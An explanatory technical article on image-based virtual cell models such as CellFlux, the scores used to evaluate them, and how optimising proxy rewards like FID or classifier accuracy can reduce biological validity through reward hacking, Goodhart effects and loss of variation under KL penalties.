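# Reward hacking and biological validity in generative models of cell images

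## Cell images, generative models and the scores used to judge them

Image-based virtual cell models are generative models that predict how cells will look under a microscope after a perturbation (a drug or genetic change applied to the cells). Their developers hope to spare drug researchers some laboratory work, since experiments need expensive reagents and weeks or months of preparation. The predicted images often look realistic, but some show impossible cells. *CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes an image from CellFlux, a leading model of 2025, that shows a nucleus outside the cytoplasm, the part of the cell that should surround it.

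Generative models of cell images produce too many images for biologists to inspect one by one, so researchers rely on computed scores. Some researchers now also train their models to raise those scores. A score can then rise while the images become no more biologically accurate, or even less so, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking.

### How a perturbation screen works

The images come from perturbation screens, which use plastic plates with dozens or hundreds of small wells, each holding a population of cells. Some wells receive a drug or a genetic modification. Control wells receive no active treatment and show what the cells look like without it. After a set time, a chemical fixative stops all activity in the cells, fluorescent dyes attach to chosen structures, and an automated microscope photographs every well. Each dye gives one channel of the image, much as red, green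 and blue make up a colour photograph.

Fixation kills the cells, so researchers using this method cannot image the same cell before and after treatment. A screen yields one set of control images and one set of treated images, and no cell in one set corresponds to a cell in the other. A model therefore has to learn how the two populations differ, and the screen provides no measurement to check its prediction for a particular cell.

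Control wells also help with batch effects, the sometimes large differences between images that come from staining, lighting or the day of the experiment. *CellFlow* (2025), the preprint that presented CellFlux under an earlier name, plots images from three batches of one drug screen. The images cluster by batch, with treated and control cells from the same batch grouped together. In this plot, the batch accounts for more of the difference between images than the drug does, so it makes sense to compare treated cells with controls from the same batch.

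### The BBBC021 dataset

BBBC021, a public screen of the human breast cancer cell line MCF-7, is a standard test for these models. According to the Broad Bioimage Benchmark Collection's *Human MCF7 cells* page, experimenters treated the cells for 24 hours with 113 small molecules at eight concentrations and photographed 13,200 fields of view. Palma, Theis and Lotfollahi (2025) report in *Predicting cell morphological responses to perturbations using generative modeling* that the screen used 55 plates of 96 wells, in batches spread over ten weeks. On every plate, six control wells received only DMSO, a solvent, and six received taxol, a drug with a known effect.

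The three channels show DNA, which marks the nucleus; F-actin, the filaments that help a cell keep its shape; and β-tubulin, which forms microtubules, the stiff tubes that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. A drug can change the image in any of these channels. Cytochalasin D, the example in DBI-INFRA's *Introduction to the BBBC021 dataset* (2026), disrupts actin. This changes how the actin stain looks, and treated cells often lose their spread-out shape.

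Models train on small crops of the original photographs. Palma and colleagues corrected uneven lighting, cut a 96×96-pixel square around each nucleus, and discarded squares that were nearly empty or badly blurred. Later groups adopted this procedure. Wu and colleagues use a version of the dataset with about 98,000 three-channel crops, covering 26 perturbations in 12 modes of action. Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, point out that the crops often clip the cytoplasm and the cell boundary, and that they are probably too small to show how a drug changes the arrangement of neighbouring cells. Any measurement of cell size from these images therefore depends partly on how much of the cell fits in the crop.

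A mode of action (MoA) is the cellular process that a drug acts on, and here it serves as a class label. For example, colchicine, nocodazole and vincristine are all labelled microtubule destabilisers because they break up microtubules. The curators of the Broad Bioimage Benchmark Collection could identify only 6 of the 12 modes of action by eye and took the other 6 from the literature. For the 6 labels taken from the literature, the visible difference may be very slight.

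Most of this work uses two larger collections alongside BBBC021. RxRx1 has about 171,000 six-channel crops of cells with a single gene silenced, and JUMP has about 424,000 five-channel crops of cells that were treated with drugs or had genes knocked out or overexpressed.

### How CellFlux makes an image

*CellFlux* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, a method for turning samples from one population into samples from another. A BBBC021 crop is a list of 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 brightness values, so each crop corresponds to a point in a space of 27,648 dimensions. Control images form one cloud of points, images of cells treated with colchicine form another, and the model has to learn how to move points from the control cloud to the colchicine cloud.

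A training step begins with two real images from the same batch: a control image $x_0$ and an image $x_1$ of a cell under perturbation $c$. The computer picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 and blends them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t = 0.25$ the blend is three quarters control and one quarter treated. As $t$ runs from 0 to 1 the blend moves along a straight line from one image to the other, at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the time and the name of the perturbation, and has to guess that velocity. The loss is the average squared error of the guess:

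$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

The two images show unrelated cells, so the velocity for any one pair depends partly on which images the computer happened to draw. Many different pairs could have produced the same blend, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of their velocities. The network learns this average velocity for every point, time and perturbation by training on many thousands of pairs.

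To generate an image, CellFlux starts from a control image and follows the learned velocity. The network gives a velocity at $t = 0$, the computer moves the image a short way in that direction, and the network gives a new velocity for the new position:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

With steps of 0.1, the image reaches $t = 1$ after ten rounds, and that final image is the prediction. The *CellFlow* preprint describes two refinements. During training, half of the control images receive random noise, which smooths the learned velocities. During sampling, the program computes one velocity with the perturbation's name and one without it, then uses 1.2 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. This slightly strengthens the name's effect on the velocity.

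A model may not need to start from a control image, though doing so seems natural for this problem. Jones and colleagues tested the choice of starting point at larger scale and got their best results from pure noise, which is where ordinary image generators start.

The loss is a sum of 27,648 squared errors, one for each pixel in each channel. None of these terms measures anatomy, such as where the edge of a nucleus lies or whether an outline in the DNA channel falls inside one in the actin channel. A misplaced nucleus raises the loss only through the brightness errors it causes, so a correctly placed nucleus that is too dim can raise it more.

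Nuclei lie inside cells in the training data, so in theory a network that reached the true minimum of the loss would reproduce this anatomy along with the rest of the real population. Actual networks stop short of that minimum, and the loss gives no special weight to errors a biologist would find absurd. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that this mismatch explains why CellFlux images can be plausible in each small region but wrong as a whole. Undertraining could be another cause, since Jones and colleagues concluded that earlier models in this field had probably trained for too little time.

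### Scores that compare sets of images

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the score that most papers on generated images report, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception-v3, which learned to classify everyday photographs, converts every image into 2,048 numbers, or features. For the generated set one computes the mean of the features, $m_g$, and their covariance matrix, $C_g$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The real set gives $m_r$ and $C_r$ in the same way. Then

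$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_g - m_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_g + C_r - 2\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and generated ones have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

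The FID formula treats each cloud of features as a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, so it ignores any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. FID also depends on the number of images, so two FIDs are comparable only when they use the same number of images and the same real reference set. Inception-v3 accepts only three colour channels, so researchers must first merge the six channels of RxRx1 into three. Papers often report an overall FID for all images together and a conditional FID, which is computed separately for each perturbation and then averaged. For CellFlux on BBBC021 these are 18.7 and 56.8, and part of the gap comes from having fewer images per drug.

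The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same features without the Gaussian assumption. It uses a formula to score how similar two images' features are, then averages the scores separately over pairs of real images, pairs of generated images, and pairs with one of each. KID is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, and it is close to zero when both sets of images come from the same population. Comparing KID values across papers requires checking the scale, because some papers multiply them by 100 and others by 1,000. For example, the CellFlux value of 0.0162 appears as 1.62 in one paper and 16.2 in another.

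Neither distance means much without a real-data score, which is the distance measured when real images replace the generated ones. Jones and colleagues obtained this score by comparing the test images with other real images from the same perturbations and experiments.

### Scores that look for biology

MoA accuracy measures whether a generated image shows the right kind of drug effect. Researchers train a classifier to identify the mode of action from real images of treated cells, then apply it to generated images. The accuracy is the share of generated images for which the classifier's prediction matches the known label of the simulated drug. Real images are again the reference, and their accuracy is far below 100%. The table compares CellFlux with two earlier models on BBBC021: PhenDiff, a diffusion model from 2024, and IMPA, the model of Palma and colleagues. The real-data values for FID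 and KID come from Jones and colleagues, and all other values come from the *CellFlow* preprint.

| Score on BBBC021 | PhenDiff | IMPA | CellFlux | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 49.5 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 3.73 |
| KID × 1,000 (lower is better) | 31.0 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 0.01 |
| MoA accuracy (higher is better) | 52.6% | 63.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% |

All three scores put the models in the same order, but the remaining gap to real images depends on which score is used. CellFlux's MoA accuracy is 1.3 points from that of real images, while its FID is five times the real-data score.

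The choice of classifier matters too. *PerturbBridge* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on measured cell features such as shape and texture. Real images scored 80.1% with this classifier and CellFlux's images scored 72.2%, a gap of almost eight points for the same model on the same dataset.

Segmentation, in which software marks the pixels that belong to each nucleus or cell, gives measurements that a biologist can read directly. Palma and colleagues used CellProfiler, a program for measuring cells. It finds nuclei by choosing the brightness cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark background in the DNA channel, then works outward from each nucleus to outline the rest of the cell in the other channels. The marked area is called a mask, and it is used to measure the number, size and brightness of the nuclei. Roundness is $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A is the area and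 $P$ is the perimeter, so a circle scores 1 and a ragged or stretched nucleus scores less. Laying the nucleus mask over the cell mask shows whether the nucleus lies inside the cell.

The outline is the weak point, because if the software misjudges where a cell ends, every measurement that depends on the outline is also wrong. Software built for real cells may well make this mistake on a generated image that doesn't look like any real cell.

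### Four senses of biological validity

Biological validity means that generated images agree with what real cells do under the stated perturbation. This involves at least four separate requirements, and a model can meet some while failing others.

The most basic requirement for biological validity is that the anatomy is possible. The nucleus has to be inside the cell, and the channels have to fit together as parts of one object. One can judge this from a single image, without knowing which drug's effect it is supposed to show.

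Realistic variation, by contrast, is a property of a whole set of images. Among cells given the same drug at the same dose, some are dividing, some are dying, and some hardly respond. A model that generated the same anatomically perfect cell a thousand times would capture none of this variation. Palma and colleagues measure variation with coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in feature space.

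A model must also produce the right response to the named perturbation. A program that ignored the drug and returned its control images unchanged would show real, anatomically possible cells with the variation of a real population, but its predictions would be useless for any drug that has an effect. Yang and colleagues likewise ask that generated images show the phenotype (the visible effect) of the requested perturbation, rather than just resemble treated cells in general. Later tests confirm that FID over a pooled set of images is a poor measure of this.

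The hardest demand on these models, and the one drug researchers care about most, is to predict the results of new experiments correctly. The usual BBBC021 test removes all images of eight compounds from training and asks the model to predict those images from the compounds' chemical structures. This is a real test, but it is easier than it sounds because each of the eight shares its mode of action with a compound outside the group. Docetaxel and epothilone B, for example, stabilise microtubules just as taxol does. A model can do well by recognising that a new molecule resembles an old one and repeating the old effect, so the test cannot assess predictions for a drug that does something new to cells. Palma and colleagues say that IMPA cannot extrapolate to phenotypes absent from its training data, and they urge users to validate its predictions by experiment.

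### Proxies, rewards and reward hacking

Each score above is a proxy for biological validity, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A proxy becomes a reward when researchers train a model to increase it, or use it to choose which of the model's images to keep. The distinction between evaluation and reward is not always clear. Researchers used FID to evaluate CellFlux, but the *CellFlow* preprint reports that they also chose the final version of each network by its FID on validation images, which gave the score some influence over the result.

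Suppose a call centre wants to help its customers. Help is hard to measure, so the managers pay a bonus for short calls. This works at first, because staff who know the answers finish sooner. Then some of them discover that hanging up on difficult callers is quicker still. Average call time keeps falling and bonuses keep rising, but customers are worse off than before.

Reward hacking occurs when a trained model's reward rises in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the gap between the true objective and the proxy used as the reward. The two agree well enough on ordinary outputs, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs where they differ. This requires no intention to cheat, because training makes high-scoring images more likely whatever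 the reason for their high scores.

Reward hacking in cell images could be subtle. Jones and colleagues note that a model which draws only typical, low-variety examples of each drug's effect may get a higher MoA accuracy than real images. Real populations include cells that barely respond, many of which the classifier gets wrong. Leaving them out raises accuracy but makes the images less like the experiment. The reward rises just as it would if the biology had improved. Wu and colleagues, who trained CellFlux on seven biological rewards, recognised this danger and added a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

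## How a score can improve while the biology gets worse

A generative model defines a probability distribution over images. Training on a reward raises the average reward of the images the model produces by moving probability towards those that score well. Much of the trouble with biological rewards comes from this averaging, as made-up examples with small numbers can show.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

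Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of policies. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, so for cell images each policy is one possible generator. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average rewards of generator $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains generators $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

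$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the images. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never worsen the images.

A proxy can rank every image correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three images have true validity 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 3 and 4. A generator that produces the best image 60% of the time and the worst 40% has an average validity of 1.2 and proxy score of 2.4. A generator that always produces the middle image has validity 1 and proxy score 3. Training that moves the generator from the mixture to the middle image raises the average score by 0.6 and lowers the average validity by 0.2.

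This example shows the main idea of Skalse and colleagues' proof that hackability is nearly unavoidable. A generator that mixes the best and worst images must produce the best one 75% of the time to match the middle image's proxy score of 3, but only 50% of the time to match its validity of 1. Between those proportions, the mixture scores lower than the middle image but is more valid. Hacking is impossible only if the two proportions agree for every generator, in which case the proxy and the true reward rank all generators identically, or if one of the rewards gives every generator the same value. Restricting the choice to generators with a nearly maximal proxy score does not remove the problem, but useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of generators.

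The theorem shows only that a harmful step exists somewhere in the space of generators, and training may never take that step. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. The theorem also treats the true reward as an average over single outputs, but biological validity includes variation across cells, which no such average can express. The definition still works if $J_{\text{true}}$ is any number that ranks whole generators, but the proof no longer applies.

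*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what researchers do in practice. The definition requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate on the outputs of a base policy, such as a model before reward training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For a model built on CellFlux, the test is whether the trained model's images are less valid than those of CellFlux itself.

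### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it, all of which have counterparts in cell images.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Suppose a score equals validity plus an independent error, with both normally distributed and equally variable across images. An image that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point more valid, with the other point coming from error. If someone selects an image because its nucleus has exactly the right area, the match may be partly due to a badly drawn outline. In this simple model, selecting higher-scoring images still improves validity on average, but by less than the score increases.

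Extremal Goodhart can make a score improve while the biology gets worse. A classifier trained on real cells may learn that fragmented nuclei indicate a microtubule destabiliser, which is a sound rule among real cells. Reward training could then produce a nucleus in thirty pieces. No real cell in the classifier's training data looked like that, so there is no evidence that the rule still holds, but the image may still score very well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

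In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are linked in nature, and an intervention breaks the link. In a real well, a drug causes all the changes in the cell, so a smaller nucleus is some evidence that the microtubules have changed too. No drug acts inside a generator, so training can shrink the nuclei in the DNA channel without changing the other channels. Nuclear size is then no longer evidence about the rest of the cell.

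Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. An image generator has no goals, but that party can be its developers. If a public leaderboard ranked models by MoA accuracy, a research group could run the classifier privately and submit only the correctly classified images.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal takes extreme values (the tail of its distribution).

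### How FID can favour a model that is always wrong

Yang and colleagues constructed a case in which FID ranks two models in the opposite order to their biological correctness.

In a toy dataset, each image has $d$ features of general appearance, such as background texture, and one phenotype feature. Half the images show cells treated with drug A and half show cells treated with drug B. The appearance features have the same distribution under both drugs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The phenotype feature is $+\delta$ under drug A and $-\delta$ under drug B. One model of these data, the shifted model, gets every phenotype right but adds a fixed vector $a$ to the appearance features, so that all its images have, for example, slightly the wrong texture. Another, the flipped model, reproduces the appearance perfectly but swaps the phenotypes, so that every image requested for drug A shows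 the effect of drug B and vice versa.

The pooled FID combines the images from both drugs. The real images and both sets of generated images then have the same covariance, with variance 1 for each appearance feature and $\delta^2$ for the phenotype, so the FID depends only on the means. The real images have mean 0 in every feature. The flipped images do too, because $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ still cancel. The shifted images have mean $a$ in the appearance features. The pooled FID is therefore 0 for the flipped model and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ for the shifted one.

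For the conditional FID, take one drug at a time. Covariances are again equal, since the phenotype feature does not vary within a drug. The flipped model's phenotype is $2\delta$ away from the real one, which gives a distance of $4\delta^2$, and the shifted model still scores $\lVert a\rVert^2$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $a$ of length 2, the results are:

| | Shifted model | Flipped model |
|---|---|---|
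| Phenotypes correct | all | none |
| Pooled FID (lower is better) | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional FID (lower is better) | 4 | 1 |

The flipped model gets the better score on both distances, although its response to the drug is always wrong. Pooled FID cannot detect the swap, however strong the phenotype. Conditional FID detects it but measures it in the same units as an irrelevant change of texture. It ranks the models wrongly only when $2\delta$ is smaller than the length of $a$. With $\delta = 1.5$, conditional FID would be 9 for the flipped model and 4 for the shifted one, which ranks them correctly.

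Yang and colleagues state that this is a constructed case, not a finding about real models. It puts all the biology into one feature, which no real network does. It shows that a low FID alone cannot prove that the responses are correct. It also shows why a pixel-style loss can give little weight to a phenotype. Setting the phenotype feature to zero removes every difference between the drugs but adds only $\delta^2/(d+1)$ to the average squared error per feature. With 2,048 features and $\delta = 0.5$, the increase is about 0.0001.

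### A reward that real cells do not maximise

A natural way to reward a realistic measurement $s$, such as the area of the nucleus, is to penalise its squared distance from the real mean $\mu$, scaled by the real variance $\sigma^2$:

$$r = -\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Wu and colleagues use this form for several of their rewards. Consider a population of generated cells with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Its average squared distance from $\mu$ is $v + (m-\mu)^2$, so its average reward is

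$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -\frac{v + (m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Real cells have $m=\mu$ and $v=\sigma^2$, which gives a score of $-1$. The maximum score, 0, requires every cell to have exactly the mean value. If real nuclei have a mean area of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, a generator whose nuclei all measure exactly 100 scores 0. One whose nuclei all measure exactly 110 scores $-0.25$, which is still higher than the score for real cells, despite the wrong mean and the lack of variation. For this kind of reward, the value to aim for is the real-data score of $-1$, and a higher score is a warning sign.

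If $\mu$ describes a whole class of drugs, training on the reward also shrinks real differences between drugs in that class. Two of them might produce mean areas of 90 and 110, but both would share the target of 100.

Under any reward that scores images one at a time, squared or not, a generator that repeats the single top-scoring image has an average score at least as high as any varied population, because an average cannot exceed the largest value it includes.

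### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

The usual defence is a KL penalty. Let $p_0$ be the starting distribution over images and $q$ the distribution after training. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)$ is the average of $\log\big(q(x)/p_0(x)\big)$ over images drawn from $q$, using natural logarithms. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If $q$ concentrates on half of the images and doubles their probability, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

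$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0).$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the short proof. Substituting $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta} = Z\,p^*(x)$ turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

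The second term does not depend on $q$. The first is never positive and is zero only when $q = p^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists have long used the same formula, which they call the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution.

The exponential makes the result sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose 10% of a model's images are exaggerated and earn a reward of 1, while the other 90% earn 0. The exaggerated share rises to 23% at $\beta = 1$, 45% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem the developers set, rather than a fault of the training algorithm. They also note that two outputs with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other as in the starting model. If CellFlux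 drew too few dividing cells, a reward that scored dividing and resting cells equally would not correct the shortage.

Apply the formula to the squared-deviation reward. Let the starting model be perfect for the measurement $s$, so that $s$ is normal with the real mean $\mu$ and the real variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$p^*(s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{\beta\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\beta+2}{\beta}\right).$$

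This is another normal distribution with the same mean, but its variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\beta}{\beta+2}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the trained variance is one third of the real value. For nuclei with a real standard deviation of 20, the formula gives:

| Penalty strength β | Variance, as share of real | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 100% | 20.0 | −1.00 | 0 |
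| 10 | 83% | 18.3 | −0.83 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 33% | 11.5 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.4 | −0.05 | 1.05 |

The starting model needed no correction, so every gain in the reward column reflects a loss of real variation. Wu and colleagues state their objective as a limit on the KL divergence, which leads to the same family of solutions. A limit of 0.22 would allow the model to lose two thirds of the variance.

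The same reward can also correct errors in the starting model. Suppose that model draws nuclei that are too large, with a mean of 130 instead of 100 and the correct standard deviation of 20. At $\beta=1$ the optimum has a mean of 110, which removes two thirds of the error, but its standard deviation is only 11.5. Whether the images are better overall depends on how much the lost variation matters. Starting with too much variation would not fully solve this problem, because for any normal starting distribution the variance at the optimum stays below $\beta\sigma^2/2$, which at $\beta=1$ is half the real value. Training may stop well short of the optimum, which would preserve more of the variation.

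### Rewards that match a whole population

A score preserves variation if it is computed on a set of images and compares their spread with that of real cells. For a feature standardised so that real cells have mean 0 and variance 1, one such loss is $m^2 + \tfrac12(v-1)^2$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the generated cells. Real cells score 0, the best possible value, and a population of identical average cells scores 0.5. Yang and colleagues train with a loss of this kind, which matches the mean and variance of many image features separately for each perturbation. Matching means and variances pooled across perturbations would not detect swapped phenotypes, for the same reason that pooled FID does not.

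Generated cells can match the mean and variance of real cells and still have the wrong distribution. A population in which half the nuclei measure 80 and half measure 120 has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, but it contains no nuclei of average size. Small groups of images also give unreliable estimates of variance, which is a problem when a screen has many perturbations.

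A per-image reward could in principle also produce the right population. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ shows that the penalised optimum equals the real distribution when $r(x) = \beta\log\big(p_{\text{real}}(x)/p_0(x)\big)$, up to a constant. This reward is high for images that the starting model produces too rarely and low for those it produces too often. But computing it requires knowing how probable each image is among real cells, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

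Researchers working on other generative models have tried to restore variety directly. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely produces, so that all good outputs become equally likely. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for differences among images generated from the same prompt. Cell biologists need variety that matches the real cell population, which neither method quite provides. If 5% of real cells are dividing, a generator that shows division in half of its images is inaccurate even though the images are varied.

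### Why classifiers reward exaggeration

An MoA classifier's probability measures how easily an image can be told apart from other classes. This is different from how typical the image is of its own class. Imagine a single feature $x$ that records damage to the microtubules. Cells treated with a destabiliser are normally distributed around $+1$, and cells from an equally common comparison class around $-1$, both with standard deviation 1. The ideal classifier gives the probability

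$$p(\text{destabiliser}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

A typical treated cell, at $x=1$, gets a probability of 0.88. A cell at $x=3$ gets 0.998, although only about 2% of treated cells lie that far out. The probability keeps rising with $x$, so the highest rewards go to cells more extreme than any in the experiment. Accuracy also favors extreme cells. The classifier correctly labels the 84% of real treated cells that fall above zero, but a generator that produced only cells at $x=3$ would reach 100%.

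With a KL penalty, the damage affects weak responders first. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and the starting model is correct, then at $\beta=1$ the optimal model multiplies each image's original probability by the classifier's output and rescales the result. Treated cells at $x=0$, to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.5, become about half as common relative to those at $x=3$ as they were in the starting model.

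A related effect occurs in guidance, which CellFlux uses to strengthen the influence of the drug's name during sampling. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies the same example of two normal classes at $+1$ and $-1$, and proves that when the guidance strength $w$ is large, the sample almost always lands beyond $\sqrt{w}$. It also considers classes that do not overlap. Guided samples still crowd towards the edge of the class farthest from the other one, even though a perfect classifier gives every member of a class the probability 1. If the network's estimates contain even small errors, strong guidance can carry samples outside the range of real data. For mixtures of normal distributions, *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance raises the classifier's confidence and reduces the variety of the samples. CellFlux's setting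 corresponds to a mild strength of 0.2, and the model starts from control images rather than noise, so these theorems show the likely direction of the effect but not its size.

### Choosing the best of N images

Best-of-N selection leaves the model untouched and simply discards its lower-scoring images. It still changes the distribution of the images that remain. A standard formula for the size of that change is

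$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=4$ the formula gives $1.386 - 0.75$, or about 0.64, and for $N=16$ it gives about 1.84. Many papers treat the formula as an equality, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With four draws, the chance of getting only bad outputs is 1/16, and the true divergence is 0.46. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is very unlikely and the rewards have no ties, which is roughly true of images scored on a continuous measurement. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous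 outputs.

Keeping the best of four images produces a divergence of only 0.64, but it can remove most of the natural variation in a measurement if the reward scores only that measurement. If the perfect starting model for nuclear area generates four images and we keep the one whose nucleus is closest to the real mean, integrating over the normal distribution shows that the selected images have only about 12% of the real variance. The standard deviation falls from 20 to about 7. A reward that combines several measurements would spread the same amount of selection over all of them and narrow each one less.

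### When the KL penalty protects and when it only slows the drift

The penalty is most useful against images that the starting model almost never produces. If the gap between the highest and lowest reward is $R$, then no image's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ at the optimum. For example, if a classifier's reward ranges from 0 to 1 and an artefact appears in one image in a thousand before training, then at $\beta=1$ it can appear in at most 2.7 images per thousand after training, however highly the classifier scores it. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so the bound places no limit on how often this artefact can appear.

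Rewards without an upper limit can make the penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and have light tails (extreme values are very rare), and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some models reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence and no improvement in quality.

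Suppose a bug in a measurement program occasionally returns a huge reward, so that the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the share of images that score about 1,000 to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08. Raising the share that score about a million to one in 100,000 also adds 10, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015, and leaves nearly all the images unchanged. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this outcome. A classifier probability cannot exceed 1 and a squared-deviation reward cannot exceed 0, so neither should fail in this way. A ratio whose denominator can approach zero would be riskier.

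None of this protects the variation across cells. Average-looking cells are already common in the starting model, so producing more of them adds little divergence. In the nuclear-area example, every finite value of $\beta$ gives too little variation, and a stronger penalty only reduces the shortfall. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that a KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that, during training, the penalty corrects the model only through images it currently generates, so once a kind of cell stops appearing among the samples, no training signal brings it back.

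The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, not from real cells, so it preserves that model's mistakes along with its strengths unless the reward discourages them.

### What a sum of several criteria can exclude

Adding criteria to a score sometimes prevents it from improving while the biology gets worse. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal true value. If its reward covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the true values are 1 and 2. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. In examples like this one, it is safe to omit criteria that together matter no more than any single criterion included. But this holds only if each room is either clean or dirty. If the robot can half-clean a room, cleaning the kitchen and half the attic has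 a true value of 1.5 and scores 0.5, while cleaning the whole attic has a true value of 1 and scores 1. Most criteria for cell images can also be partly met, so adding more of them may not prevent such reversals.

For cells, a second criterion can prevent the exaggeration that a classifier rewards. In the earlier example, where the feature $x$ is centred on $+1$ in treated cells, this criterion could be a squared-deviation reward, $-(x-1)^2$, added to the classifier's probability. Moving from $x=1$ to $x=3$ then gains 0.12 from the classifier and loses 4 from the other term. The best value of $x$ is about 1.09, close to a typical treated cell. But a generator that produces this value every time still gets the highest average reward. Adding more per-image rewards cannot make a varied population score higher than one that repeats the best image, because their sum is still a per-image reward.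 With four squared-deviation rewards of equal weight, real cells would average $-4$, while a population of identical average cells would still score 0.

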